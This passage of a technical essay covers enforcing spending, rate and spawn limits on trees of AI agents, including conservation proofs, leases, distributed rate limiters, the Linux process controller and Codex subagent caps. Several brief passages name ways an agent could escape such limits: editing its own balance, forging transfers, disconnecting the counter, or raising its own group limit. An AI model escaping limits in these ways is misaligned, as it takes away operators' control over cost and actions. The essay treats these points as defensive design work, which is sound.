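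A tree of agents can use the same method with dollars in place of rights. Let B be the original budget, A the sum of all agents' unspent allowances, T the money in transfers under way, H the reservations for calls in flight, and S the money spent. The claim is that after every event

A + T + H + S = B,

and that no allowance, transfer or reservation is ever negative. Unspent allowances plus spending then never exceed the original budget, and spending alone cannot exceed it either.

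The proof is by induction over events. At the start the root holds everything, so A = B and the other terms are zero. Suppose the claim holds before an event. There are four kinds:

- **Spend.** An agent that holds at least r moves r from its allowance into a reservation. When the call ends at a cost of c, which is at most r, c moves to S and r − c goes back to the agent.
- **Split.** A parent that holds at least x subtracts x from its allowance, and a new child starts with x.
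- **Transfer.** A sender that holds at least x subtracts x, which moves into T. When the message arrives, x moves from T to the receiver. If the message never arrives, x stays in T.
- **Return.** A child that has finished transfers its remaining allowance to its parent. (If agents return credit in the same way, the root can also detect when the whole tree has stopped.)

Each event only moves money, so the sum stays the same. Each check involves only the balance of the agent giving up the money, and no other agent can reduce that balance. If each agent handles its own events one at a time, nothing elsewhere can invalidate a check, so the claim holds however the agents' events are interleaved.

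*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves a fuller version that also covers crashes and calls with an unknown outcome. Zhu and Wang treat the budget as separate units and show that each unit has exactly one owner at every moment. They explain that checking whether the children's budgets fit within their parent's is not enough, because a check of a single moment cannot detect a child that still holds an allowance after the parent has taken it back. The machine-checked proof in *L3M* has a similar gap, since it covers one batch of loans from parents to children and would need a further invariant for later loans and returns.

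### Faults that break the proof

If a transfer arrives twice, the receiver adds x twice, although the sender subtracted it only once. Keeping cumulative totals, as the bounded counter does, prevents this, and so does giving each transfer a unique number. Money can also be counted twice when a child returns what it has left. If a child reports $10 left over and the parent adds $10 to its own balance, but the child keeps the money, both can spend it. *Token Budgets* prevents this by using up the child's budget in the same operation that merges the leftover amount into the parent's.

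An agent that can edit its own balance or forge a transfer can increase the total allowance. The software therefore has to store balances where agents can't edit them and verify who sent each transfer.

Restoring an agent from an old backup can let it spend the same money twice. If an agent has $20 when the software makes a backup, then spends $15 and restarts from the backup, it can spend $35 in total. Balegas and colleagues assume that a data centre keeps its records through a crash. If the data centre fails permanently, they suggest recovering its rights from the other replicas' records. That would be unsafe for an agent budget, because those records may omit the lost machine's last calls, which the provider will still bill for.

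Negative amounts break the limit even though the sum stays correct. Suppose a parent with $100 splits off −$50 for a child. The parent now has $150 and the child has −$50, which still add up to $100, but the parent can spend $150. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) reports this fault in version 0.0.3 of a Python library that controls which tools an agent can use at each stage of a conversation. The library deducts a child's allowance from its parent's budget so that the two cannot spend the same money. Since version 0.0.4, every amount must be finite and non-negative, and a child cannot be unlimited in any resource that its parent has a limit on.

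An agent can exceed its share even when the split is correct. Concordat has no information about model prices, so the application has to charge dollar costs itself, and a run stops once the balance reaches zero. If the application charges only after each call, every agent can overshoot its share, as with any post-call check. Concordat protects token budgets better because it caps each response at the number of tokens left. Sikaroudi's experiments tested whether agents obtained a customer's consent before changing a booking, so they provide no evidence about budgets.

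### Stranded budget and how to reduce it

Suppose a parent splits $100 equally among five children. One child needs $32, but the software refuses its next call once it has spent $20. The other four are still working and have spent $5 each, so they hold $60 between them. The tree has spent only $40 of its $100, leaving more than enough for the other $12 the first child needs.

An operator can reduce this waste by having the parent hold back a reserve, letting the busy child borrow from its siblings, or having the parent hand out the money in smaller portions. The table shows each method for the same five children, using the bounded counter's rule for borrowing.

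| Scheme | First allowance per child | Busy child's requests for more | Result for the busy child | Left with siblings | Left with parent |
| :- | -: | -: | :- | -: | -: |
| Equal split | $20 | not allowed | stops at $20 | $60 | $0 |
| Reserve of $40 | $12 | 1 | finishes | $28 | $20 |
| Borrowing from siblings | $20 | 2 | finishes with $3 over | $45 | $0 |
| Portions of $5 | $5 | 6 | finishes with $3 over | $0 | $45 |

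Under the borrowing rule, when the busy child has nothing left, it asks a sibling that holds $15 for money. It gets half the difference between their balances, $7.50, spends it, and then gets another $7.50 from a second sibling. The parent doesn't need to be involved, but a sibling that gives money away may later run short.

A reserve needs the fewest messages if only one or two children exceed their share. But the parent has to guess the reserve's size in advance, and if it is too large, the children constantly have to request more.

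Smaller portions leave less of the allowance stranded, at most about one portion per agent. Halving the portion size halves that maximum but doubles the number of requests. Each portion has to cover at least one reservation, or no child can start, as happened with Khan's smaller three-way split. If it covers exactly one, every call has to go through the parent, which becomes a central ledger again.

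All three schemes slow down as the allowance runs out, because agents ask more often for what remains. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina suggest that a site count its failed requests and pause before trying again. They also have each site ask for more room before it reaches its limit, so that work can continue while the request is pending.

### When agents cannot communicate

These remedies fail when messages cannot get through. Suppose the network splits a tree in two while $10 remains unallocated, and an agent on each side then wants to make a $10 call. Zhu and Wang prove that no scheme can both keep the limit and grant every affordable request during such a split.

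If only the agent in the left half makes a request, a scheme that grants every affordable request must approve it, because the tree has enough money. The same is true if only the agent in the right half makes a request. If both do, each half has the same information as when its agent asked alone, so both approve, and the tree spends $20 when it had $10. Choosing at random does not help, because if each half sometimes approves, both will sometimes approve together.

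Dividing the money in advance protects the limit but means refusing some affordable requests. If the $10 belongs to the left half, the right half must refuse its agent even if the left half never spends the money. Each half can keep spending what its agents held when the connection failed.

An operator could instead let every isolated group spend up to the last known balance. If m groups each treat the remaining r dollars as their own, the overshoot is at most (m − 1)r. With $60 left and three groups, the agents could spend $180, which is $120 too much. The same choice arises even without a network failure whenever an agent has to decide before a message can reach it.

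### Leases and reissued money

If a child crashes, its allowance is unusable until the parent can take it back. With a lease, the allowance expires at a set time unless the parent renews it, so the parent can take it back without an answer from the child. But the child may still be running after the lease expires, and its earlier calls may still be in flight.

The parent first has to allow for differences between clocks. If a lease ends at noon and the two clocks differ by at most two seconds, the child may keep starting calls until the parent's clock shows 12:00:02. If there is no known bound on the difference, no waiting time is safe. Even with accurate clocks, the child's program could check the lease just before noon, pause for ten seconds and then send a call after the lease has ended.

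To prevent this, the service that receives the call also has to check whether the allowance is still valid. Zhu and Wang send all calls through a gateway and give an allowance a higher number each time it is reissued. Once the gateway has recorded the new number, it rejects new requests that carry an older one. This check, called a fence, does not depend on clocks, but it does not cancel calls the gateway has already accepted.

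Because of those accepted calls, a timeout never justifies a refund. In Zhu and Wang's example, a budget covers two payments, and agents A and B may make one each. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply gets lost. The controller stops waiting, takes back A's unit and gives it to B, which makes another payment. Then A's payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments on a budget for two. A longer timeout would not solve this, because the controller cannot tell a payment that never happened from one whose confirmation is late.

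How far an early reissue can push spending over the limit depends on what the old holder can still do. Suppose a child with a $20 lease has spent $5, has $3 reserved for a call in flight and has $12 unused. If a fence stops new calls from the child and the parent then reissues the full $20, the old and new holders can spend $28 in total, which is $8 over the limit. Without a fence, the old child can also spend its remaining $12, so the total can reach $40. Each further early reissue can add another $20.

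The parent can safely reissue the unused $12 once the fence is in place, as long as it has a reliable record of the other $8. The $3 must stay charged until the call's outcome is known. Zhu and Wang's protocol is stricter and reissues nothing until every old call has a settled outcome or the operator has written off its reservation. A settled outcome means either a receipt with the actual cost or proof that the gateway never accepted the call and never will.

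Zhu and Wang checked all 16,592 reachable states of a small model with two units of budget and two agents, and found no violation. When they added a refund on timeout, the checker found a violation within a few steps. They also ran ten test schedules on real processes, killing a process nine times, and spending stayed within the budget throughout. The tests used scripted events instead of language models, and the prototype with real processes did not include transfers between separate ledgers.

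The guarantee also depends on what the outside service can confirm. If the service issues receipts but cannot prove that a call never ran, a lost reply may leave that call's reservation permanently charged. If the agent itself provides the only record of a call's cost, the ledger's sums will be consistent, but the real bill can still exceed the budget.

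## Rate limits enforced by many machines at once

Dividing a budget in advance prevents overshoot but can leave money unused in shares that don't need it. Operators of large web services often let each machine admit requests immediately and exchange counts with the others later, tolerating a small excess instead. They do this mostly for rate limits, where an excess in one second hardly matters in the next. The same methods could cap an agent tree whose calls pass through several gateways, which are servers that check each call before forwarding it. The size of the excess would then depend on how quickly the gateways exchange counts.

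### Buckets and windows

A token bucket is a counter that refills at a fixed rate up to a maximum. Its tokens are permits to make a request, unrelated to the tokens of text that a model processes. If the bucket holds at most b permits and gains r per second, the software updates it at each request:

permits = min(b, permits + r × seconds since the last update)

It then admits the request and removes a permit if at least one is left, and otherwise refuses the request. In any period of t seconds, the bucket can admit at most b + rt requests, because it starts with at most b permits and gains at most rt. *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (Farkiani, Liu and Crowley, 2026) used a bucket of 100 permits that gained 80 a minute, so it could admit 100 + 5 × 80 = 500 requests in five minutes. In the first minute it could admit 180, more than twice its refill rate.

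The maximum matters because unused permits would otherwise pile up. *Hardware-Transparent I/O Governance in Disaggregated Heterogeneous Storage* (Chowdhury, Shah and Lee, 2026) reports that an early version of Oracle's storage limiter had no maximum, so idle databases saved up hours' worth of permits, then monopolised the disks for minutes when they became active again. Oracle now caps saved permits at one second's worth.

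A fixed window is simpler than a bucket. The software counts the requests in each calendar minute, for example, and resets the count when the next minute begins. But with a limit of 60 a minute, an agent can make 60 calls just before noon and 60 just after, so 120 go through within a second or two. A rolling window prevents this by storing the time of every request and counting those in the last 60 seconds. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) puts the storage needed at 8 bytes per request, or 800 bytes for a limit of 100, compared with 16 bytes for a bucket. That adds up for a service with a million users but is trivial for an operator with one agent tree.

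### Limiters that exchange estimates

Suppose a provider with ten data centres wants to limit a customer to 100 megabits per second (Mbps). If each data centre enforces a limit of 100 Mbps, the customer can reach 1,000 Mbps in total. If each enforces 10 Mbps, the customer gets the full 100 only when its traffic is spread evenly across all ten. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) studies how to make many limiters behave like a single token bucket.

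In the designs by Raghavan and colleagues, each limiter regularly measures local demand at short intervals, averages the result with earlier ones to smooth it, and sends this estimate to a few other limiters chosen at random. These exchanges, known as gossip, gradually spread the estimates to all limiters without a central server. Raghavan and colleagues tried three ways of using these estimates.

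The global token bucket gives every limiter a bucket that refills at the full global rate. Each limiter removes permits for its own traffic and for its latest estimate of the traffic at the other limiters. If that estimate is out of date, the limiter keeps removing permits at the wrong rate.

Global random drop has no bucket. When estimated total demand exceeds the limit, every limiter discards the same random share of its traffic:

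share discarded = (demand − limit) / demand

If demand is 12.5 Mbps and the limit is 10 Mbps, each limiter discards 20%, which leaves 10 Mbps. But if demand has doubled to 25 Mbps since the last estimate, the limiters still discard only 20%, and 20 Mbps gets through.

Flow proportional share relies on TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, whose senders slow down when packets go missing. Each limiter has a bucket with a local rate proportional to the number of TCP connections it serves. If one limiter serves three connections and another serves seven, they get 3 and 7 Mbps of a 10 Mbps limit. A connection slowed by something other than the limiter counts for less. If it sends 10 kilobits per second while an unhindered one sends 20, it counts as half. The number of connections changes more slowly than the traffic on them, so out-of-date counts do less harm.

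Raghavan and colleagues tested the designs with that three-to-seven split, a 10 Mbps limit and a 40-millisecond round trip between the limiters. Traffic under all three averaged about 10 Mbps over one second. Over a tenth of a second, traffic was bursty under the global token bucket and global random drop, while flow proportional share closely matched a single central bucket.

The designs differed more in fairness, which the researchers measured with Jain's index. For k connections with speeds x₁ to xₖ, the index is

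(x₁ + … + xₖ)² / (k × (x₁² + … + xₖ²))

and equals 1 when all speeds are the same. If seven of ten connections share everything equally and three get nothing, it is 0.7. The global token bucket scored about 0.7, because the limiter with seven connections took almost all the capacity. Global random drop scored close to 1, better than the central bucket, and flow proportional share did about as well as the central bucket.

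With more than 50 limiters, global random drop no longer held the total to the limit, and extra messages did not help. Flow proportional share still held a 50 Mbps limit with 490 limiters. Raghavan and colleagues report that its message traffic was less than 3% of that limit, but they also give a figure of 23 kilobits per second for each limiter, which comes to about 11 Mbps for all 490, or 23% of the limit. The cost of this traffic would be negligible compared with that of model calls.

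In a recent replication, *Distributed Rate Limiter*, Torre, Chang and Wang rebuilt the designs. Their first version of global random drop peaked near 20 Mbps on a 10 Mbps limit. By the time the estimate reached 10 Mbps, true traffic was already higher. They had to start discarding packets at 90% of the limit and discard 50% more than the formula requires, and the total still settled around 10.4 Mbps. Flow proportional share was stable, with 6.2 Mbps at one limiter and 3.6 Mbps at the other.

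These methods suit network traffic better than agents. A TCP sender slows down when a limiter discards its packets, but an agent may respond to a refusal by retrying immediately. Out-of-date weights can also make the local limits add up to more than the total limit. Suppose two gateways serve five agents each, so each gateway gets half the limit. Ten more agents start at the first gateway, which raises its share to 15/20, or 75%. Until the second gateway receives the new figure, it keeps its 50% share, and the two gateways together allow 125% of the limit.

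One remedy is for limiters to transfer allowance to each other instead of each calculating its own share. *Structural Analysis and Optimal Design of Distributed System Throttlers* (2017) has servers adjust their limits by comparing conditions with their neighbours, and proves that the sum of the limits stays constant. Delayed messages could still raise the sum unless the server giving up allowance lowers its limit before the other raises its own, as in the demarcation protocol.

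Oracle's limiter lets a busy storage server borrow unused capacity from idle ones, but changes each server's limit by at most 5% of its capacity at a time. On an eight-server test cluster, Chowdhury and colleagues found that once the total had settled, it was within 5% of the limit even when the load fell very unevenly. In a separate simulation of three servers with the same settings, average throughput was more than 5% away from the limit in 54% of two-second periods. Allowing changes of up to 20% raised this to 92%.

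### How far local admission can overshoot

These experiments measure typical behaviour and don't give a worst case. Bounding the worst case requires a cap on how quickly each limiter can admit requests by itself and a maximum delay before it receives the other limiters' counts.

Suppose N gateways share a limit on the total number of requests. Each has a local bucket that holds up to b permits and gains r per second. The sync interval D is the longest time before one gateway receives what the others have admitted. At some moment the shared limit runs out. Every gateway receives the news within D seconds and stops. Until then, its own bucket admits at most b + rD requests, so together they can exceed the limit by at most

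N(b + rD).

With 50 gateways, 20 requests a second at each, a two-second interval and no burst allowance, the excess is at most 50 × 20 × 2 = 2,000 requests, or $100 at 5 cents each. If each gateway could also save up 10 permits, the excess could grow by another 500 requests, or $25.

The bound is an amount, not a percentage. An extra $100 is negligible on a budget of $100,000 but triples the spending on a budget of $50.

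D is easy to underestimate. Suppose each gateway reports to a central ledger every two seconds and receives the current total in reply. A request that arrives just after one report isn't included until the next, two seconds later. Another gateway may have received its total just before that report reached the ledger, so it may take up to two more seconds to get a total that includes the request. D is then four seconds plus network delays, and the possible excess doubles to 4,000 requests, or $200.

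D is much longer if gateways report only the costs of completed calls. A call that takes a minute stays out of the ledger for that minute, so D rises from 2 seconds to 62, and the bound rises to 62,000 requests, or $3,100. The overshoot from calls in flight in Khan's experiment had the same cause. If gateways report a reservation as soon as they admit a call, the length of the call no longer adds to D.

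An operator who knows D can prevent the overshoot by stopping early. With a hard limit of $1,000 and a possible excess of $100, the gateways should refuse requests once the shared count reaches $900. The total then cannot pass $1,000, though up to $100 may go unspent. Alternatively, the gateways could check every request with the ledger after $900. This would be slower but would allow the rest to be spent safely, provided the ledger first waits for every gateway's final count.

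### Failing open and failing closed

If gateways keep admitting requests while they cannot exchange counts, neither D nor the overshoot has a maximum. The 50 gateways in the example admit 1,000 requests a second, so the overspending can grow by $50 every second, or $180,000 in an hour.

A limiter fails open if it admits requests it cannot check, and fails closed if it refuses them. Failing closed restores the bound, with each gateway refusing all requests once its latest counts from the others are more than D seconds old. If one gateway crashes, the other 49 can avoid stopping too by assuming it admitted the most it could have before it stopped, b + rD requests.

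For rates, Raghavan and colleagues suggest a less drastic response. They note that N completely disconnected limiters could together admit N times the limit. If every limiter stores the original number N, it can lower its limit by 1/N of the original for each limiter it loses contact with. When all are isolated, each enforces 1/N of the limit, and the shares add up to the full limit for as long as the disconnection lasts. This doesn't work for a lifetime total, because a gateway can't tell from its share of a rate how much money is left. The gateways would need shares of the remaining budget, allotted before the connection failed.

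Engineers who build rate limiters often prefer to fail open, which means letting requests through when the limiter breaks. Guan argues that losing a few counts is better than turning away all legitimate traffic. *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (Kosorin, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) describes Backpressure, a program that checks each call to a model provider against a shared counter. If the counter does not respond, Backpressure logs a warning and lets the call proceed. The provider still enforces its own rate limit, so the worst result is a batch of rejected calls. But if a budget exists only in the operator's counter, failing open leaves it unenforced while the counter is down.

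Failing closed has its own dangers, as an outage at Google Cloud in June 2025 showed. A new quota policy contained blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. According to the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes, the blank fields made the program that checks quotas crash repeatedly. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* mentions tens of thousands of outage reports for services including Spotify and Discord. Google restored most regions within two hours by bypassing the quota check, according to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*.

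Google's check applied to requests from all its customers, so its failure stopped them all. If a ledger serves only one agent tree, its failure stops only that tree, and the agents can usually resume later. Failing closed is therefore much less disruptive for a tree's budget than for a public service. It is also safer against the agents themselves, because an agent that can overload or disconnect the counter can escape a limit that fails open.

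### Three ways to keep the count

A single authoritative counter, permits handed out in batches, and local counting with later reconciliation behave differently in the 50-gateway example:

| Design | Most it can overshoot | Delay for each call | If the counter is unreachable |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One authoritative counter | zero | one round trip | all calls stop, or the limit no longer applies |
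| Batches of 40 permits per gateway | zero | none until a batch runs out | each gateway uses up its batch, then stops |
| Local counts, two-second sync interval | 2,000 requests, or $100 | none | overshoot grows by $50 a second unless the gateways stop |

The zeros assume reservations that cover the full cost of each call.

Kosorin and colleagues measured the delay a single counter adds. Backpressure checks and deducts from all its limits in one indivisible step on a central server. Across 88,000 checks, that step took 1.5 milliseconds at the median and 9 at the 99th percentile, with the server in the same data-centre zone as the callers. A counter on another continent would add perhaps a tenth of a second, which is still short compared with a model call that takes several seconds.

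Capacity shouldn't be a problem either. If each of the 781 agents in the earlier example made a call every ten seconds, the counter would need to handle 78 checks a second. At 1.5 milliseconds per check, it could handle several hundred a second.

Experiments with Backpressure also show why a shared counter needs reservations. The simulated provider allowed 60 requests and 12,000 tokens a second and returned answers of random length. When Backpressure deducted only an estimate based on the input, the provider rejected 39% of requests. Correcting the count after each answer reduced this to 6%, and reserving the maximum number of tokens beforehand reduced it to 3.6%. Agents used 94% of the token limit when unused reservations were refunded, compared with 74% when they were not. Databricks also uses reservation and settlement to enforce limits on its own model service.

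The remaining 3.6% probably arose because Backpressure refilled its buckets continuously, while the simulated provider renewed its allowance once a second. A burst that Backpressure permitted could therefore exceed what the provider allowed in that second.

A backup copy can weaken the guarantee of a single counter. Guan describes this for Redis Cluster, a database that many rate limiters use. The main server confirms a new count before the backup has received it, so if the main server crashes first, the backup takes over with the older count. If the backup is one second behind and the gateways admit 1,000 requests a second, 1,000 requests are missing from the count. A network split can also leave two servers each acting as the main one, and the database later discards the counts of one of them. These errors soon stop mattering for a per-second limit, but they permanently distort a lifetime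 budget, so a ledger for such a budget must wait until a backup has stored each deduction before it admits the call.

Batches avoid both the round trip and the overshoot, for the same reason that divided allowances do, but they can leave permits unused. In the example, 50 gateways could each hold 40 permits when the ledger runs out, so up to 2,000 requests' worth of budget, or $100, could sit at quiet gateways while busy ones reject calls. Local counting with a two-second interval exceeds the limit by the same 2,000 requests. In both designs, contacting the ledger more often reduces this number.

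ByteByteGo's *High Performance Rate Limiting at Databricks* reports that Databricks, a data and AI company, considered batches but rejected them because its engineers expected awkward cases when a client starts up, when its permits expire and when it runs out of them. They chose local counting because the service had to handle millions of requests a second. Clients admit requests by default and report their counts about every 100 milliseconds, and the server replies with instructions on what to reject. The slowest checks became about ten times faster, and the engineers aimed to keep the excess within about 5% of the limit. At that reporting interval, D in the 50-gateway example would be about 0.2 seconds, and the excess would be at most 200 requests, or $10.

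Databricks first told clients to reject a share of requests, computed with the same formula as global random drop. It later replaced this with token buckets whose balance can go below zero. A customer who exceeds the limit has to wait until refills bring the balance back to zero, so the average over a longer period stays close to the limit. Waiting can't correct an overspend of a lifetime budget, because that budget never refills.

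OpenAI combines two of these designs for Codex and its video generator, Sora. *Beyond rate limits* (Cohen, 2026) explains that the system checks rate limits and credit balances before each request but deducts credits a little later, to keep a complete audit trail. If the delay lets a customer overspend the balance, OpenAI refunds the difference. This protects the customer's money, but the agent has still made the extra calls and taken any actions that followed, so a refund doesn't help an operator who wants to limit deletions or deployments.

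For most agent trees, the single counter is the best of these designs. Model calls are slow enough that the round trip to the counter adds little to the total time, and few trees make enough calls to overload one server. Batches are useful when agents run on several continents or must keep working through network failures. Local counting makes sense for operations that are frequent, harmless and use few resources, or with a margin at least as large as the bound.

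Agents that keep retrying after a refusal can also use up capacity that others need, because some providers, including OpenAI, count rejected requests towards the rate limit. Farkiani and colleagues had each client slow down after a rejection and speed up again after a success. With occasional shared statistics on rejections, this cut rejections by up to 97% compared with the usual method of waiting longer after each failure, though the work took somewhat longer. With Backpressure, a refused task instead gives up its place and waits until the counter is expected to have room.

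### Why a rate limit never bounds a lifetime total

Even a perfectly enforced rate limit permits b + rt requests in t seconds, and that number grows as long as the tree of agents runs. The bucket that admits 500 requests in five minutes admits 115,300 in a day. At 5 cents each, those requests cost $5,765, even if no machine ever exceeds its limit.

A deadline turns the formula into a bound on total requests. If the same tree has to stop after eight hours, it can make at most 100 + 80 × 480 = 38,500 requests, which would cost $1,925. The deadline has to apply to every subagent, including one that started a minute before the end. Alternatively, the operator can set the refill rate to zero, which turns the bucket into an ordinary budget of b requests.

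Software written for rate limits may not be safe for enforcing total limits. When Backpressure finds no stored record for a bucket, it creates a full bucket. A per-minute limit recovers from this within minutes, but a lifetime budget would start over, so a tree whose counter lost its records three times could spend four times its budget. Automatic expiry has the same effect. Guan's design deletes a user's record after a period without requests, so a tree that paused for long enough would come back with a full allowance.

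A monthly budget is also a fixed window, so a tree of agents with $100 a month can spend $100 on the last evening of June and another $100 the next morning. If nobody stops it, it can spend $1,200 in a year.

A rate limit is still useful alongside a lifetime budget because it sets the r in the overdraft bound and limits the damage while a person decides whether to step in. At 80 requests a minute and 5 cents each, a tree that has escaped its budget spends $4 a minute, plus up to $5 for a full bucket. If the operator takes half an hour to notice, the delay costs at most $125.

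## Caps on spawning: the Linux process limit and coding agents

A limit on the number of agents is easier to enforce than a spending limit, because each new agent adds one to the count and there is no price to estimate. Operating systems have long enforced similar limits on running programs. The Linux process limit shows that a cap on a whole tree of processes can hold even when every branch is adding processes at once.

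### The fork bomb

A process is a running program. On Linux, a process starts another by calling fork, which copies the caller. A fork bomb is a program that only copies itself, and its copies do the same. If every process forks once per round, one process becomes 1,024 after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty. The machine soon cannot start any other program, including the command an administrator would use to kill the bomb.

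The Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* describes a remedy, the pids controller. An administrator places a process in a control group and writes a maximum into a file called pids.max. Every new process starts in its parent's group, so all the descendants of the original process stay in the group unless someone moves them. Groups can contain other groups, and a group's count includes the processes in every group below it.

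A memory limit is a poor substitute because each copy a fork bomb makes of itself needs little memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a fork bomb will probably use up the available process numbers before it reaches a memory limit. The controller also counts threads, the parts of a program that run in parallel, so a program with 30 threads counts as 30 toward the limit. By default, pids.max is set to "max", which means there is no limit.

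### One fork, step by step

Suppose an operator runs an agent service in a group limited to 100 processes. Inside it is a smaller group, limited to 20, for the commands of one agent. The smaller group holds 12 processes and the service holds 98 in total. When one of the 12 forks, the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, does the following before the new process can run:

1. It adds one to the smaller group's count, which becomes 13. The limit is 20, so it continues.
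2. It adds one to the service's count, which becomes 99. The limit is 100, so it continues.
3. It repeats this for any larger groups around the service, except the outermost one, which has no limit. If every group has room, the fork goes ahead.

If the service had already held 100 processes, its count would have become 101 at the second step. The kernel would then have subtracted one from both counts and refused the fork. When it refuses a fork, the kernel returns an error code that means "try again", and the calling program determines what happens next.

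The order of these steps prevents the race in Khan's experiment, where three children read the same balance before any of them had changed it. The Linux kernel adds to a count and reads the result in one indivisible operation. If two processes fork at the same moment with one place left under a limit of 100, one gets a count of 100 and the other gets 101, so only the process that gets 100 succeeds.

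The count always includes every living process in the group, plus any forks the kernel is still checking. A fork succeeds only if the count, including the new process, is within the limit. Therefore, forks alone cannot push the number of living processes over the limit, regardless of their timing or how many processors the machine has.

The method sometimes rejects a fork that would have stayed within the limit. Suppose a group is at its limit of 100 processes and a fork raises the count to 101. Before the kernel undoes that addition, another process exits, which lowers the count to 100. A second fork raises it to 101 again and fails, although only 99 processes are alive. The count is wrong for only a tiny fraction of a second, so a retry will usually succeed.

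Operators can also see how often the limit takes effect. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, a group's event counter by default includes refusals anywhere in its subtree. A sudden rise in that counter may be the first sign of a runaway program.

### When the count can exceed the limit

The Linux kernel documentation lists two ways for a group to hold more processes than its limit allows. An administrator can lower the limit below the current count, or move processes into the group from elsewhere. If a group holds 50 processes and its limit drops to 20, the kernel doesn't kill the extra 30, so the group stays over its limit until enough processes exit. In the documentation's example, an administrator sets the limit of a shell's group to zero. The shell keeps running but can't start even a command that prints a line of text.

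A comment in the Linux kernel's source code describes a third, rarer case. Moving processes between groups frees their places in the old group. If the move then fails, the kernel has to put the processes back, even if new ones have taken those places in the meantime.

In all three cases, someone with permission to manage groups has intervened. An agent with that permission could raise its own limit or move itself to another group. The guarantee therefore holds only if the operator runs the agent under an account that cannot change these settings.

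Linux also has an older limit on the number of processes per user, but it doesn't suit a tree of agents. It counts all processes under one account, so two unrelated trees running under that account share a single limit. If a developer's account has a limit of 1,000 and an agent's fork bomb reaches it, the developer can't open a new terminal window either. A tree whose processes run under several accounts can exceed the limit for any one account, and processes with administrator privileges are exempt.

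### Why the process limit works

The pids controller meets the three conditions for zero overshoot. The same kernel creates every process on a machine, so no spawn can bypass the count. The kernel adds to the count in one indivisible step, so two forks can't take the same place. And each fork adds exactly one, so the kernel doesn't have to estimate how much to add.

The group limit still caps only the number of processes alive at once. If a fork bomb fills a group limited to 500 processes and some copies exit, others immediately take their places. The bomb can continue for days, using processor time and blocking legitimate work in the same group. The rest of the machine can still start processes, so an administrator can kill the whole group.

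The controller also cannot count AI agents. An agent that compiles a large program may create hundreds of processes, while a subagent on a provider's server creates none on the customer's machine. An operator can use pids.max to contain the commands that agents run, but limiting the agents themselves requires a counter in the software that starts them. If a tree of agents runs on several machines, each kernel counts only its own processes, so the operator needs a shared counter or must divide the limit among the machines.

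### Four kinds of cap

Agent software can limit the depth of the tree, the number of children per agent, the number of agents alive at once, or the number ever started. The table shows how many subagents each cap permits alone and in two combinations.

| Cap | Most subagents alive at once | Most subagents ever started |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Depth of 2 | unlimited | unlimited |
| 5 children per agent over its lifetime | unlimited | unlimited |
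| 10 alive at once in the whole tree | 10 | unlimited |
| 100 ever started in the whole tree | 100 | 100 |
| Depth of 2, 5 children per agent at a time | 30, if parents outlive their children | unlimited |
| Depth of 2, 5 children per agent over its lifetime | 30 | 30 |

A cap of ten subagents running at once still allows thousands to run in sequence. If each subagent finishes in a minute and another takes its place, the tree starts 600 an hour, or 4,800 in eight hours. At 50 cents each, those 4,800 cost $2,400.

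A depth cap of 1 would not lower that number, because the root can start all 4,800 itself. A cap on children per agent still allows an endless chain in which each agent starts one more.

A cap on the number of children an agent has *at a time* doesn't limit the total number of active agents if a parent can finish before its children. Suppose the root may have five active children, and each of those may have five. That allows 5 + 25 = 30 subagents. But if a child starts five subagents and finishes while they are still working, the root can start another child, which can do the same. The number of active subagents can then grow without limit, even though no agent has more than five active children. Linux avoids this problem because a process stays in its group after its parent exits.

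Caps on depth and on children per agent are the easiest to enforce. An agent's depth is its parent's depth plus one and never changes, so the software can check it without looking at the rest of the tree. An agent's children are also easy to count. A cap on the whole tree needs a shared counter that handles simultaneous requests correctly, as the kernel's does.

A cap on the number of agents alive at once is also harder to enforce because the software must track when agents finish. If it misses that an agent has finished, it keeps counting that agent and refuses new ones unnecessarily. If it stops counting an agent too early, for example because a slow agent has timed out but is still running, the true number can exceed the cap. A count of all agents ever started avoids both errors because it never goes down. An operator can also divide a cap on total starts in advance by allowing each subagent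 to start a set number of others.

Agents that wait for their children can also block one another. Suppose a tree allows three active subagents, and a waiting subagent still counts toward the limit. The root starts A, A starts B, and B starts C. If C requests another subagent and the software makes it wait until one finishes, C will wait forever, because B is waiting for C and A is waiting for B. Refusing the request immediately is safer, since C can then do the work itself.

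### Codex

According to Willison's *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, OpenAI made subagents generally available in Codex on 16 March 2026, after several weeks of preview. The original settings capped open subagents at six and depth at 1, so the main agent could start subagents but they could not start their own. At most seven agents, including the main one, could therefore be open at once.

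Codex's depth limit was at first a fixed number. OpenAI's *feat: cap number of agents*, an early code change, made Codex reject any spawn that would go too deep and return an error message to the model. OpenAI's *Add configurable agent spawn depth (#12251)* later let users choose the maximum and turned off the tools for working with other agents once a subagent reached that depth. Removing those tools makes the model less likely to make requests that Codex would refuse, but Codex still enforces the limit by checking depth at each spawn.

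OpenAI now lists a cap on open subagents per session, excluding the main agent. If the user doesn't set the cap, Codex chooses a default, which OpenAI doesn't specify. Nested subagents probably count toward the cap because it applies to the whole session, but the description doesn't mention them. The list no longer includes a depth setting, so anyone who relied on the old maximum depth of 1 would need to test whether the installed version still enforces it.

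OpenAI has also relaxed the rules for when Codex delegates work. At first, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. Now an instruction in a project's AGENTS.md file, which tells coding agents how to work on that project, can also trigger delegation. Anyone who can edit that file can cause Codex to start subagents, so users can no longer reliably limit subagents just by not asking for them.

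A cap on how many agents can be open at once does little to limit their total number. OpenAI describes an experimental Codex tool that reads a table and starts one subagent for each row, so a table with 3,000 rows leads to 3,000 subagents, even if only six may run at once. Each subagent has a default time limit of 30 minutes, so the batch could take up to 3,000 × 0.5 / 6 = 250 hours. The time limit and the number of rows together bound the total running time at 1,500 agent-hours, which the cap of six could not do alone.

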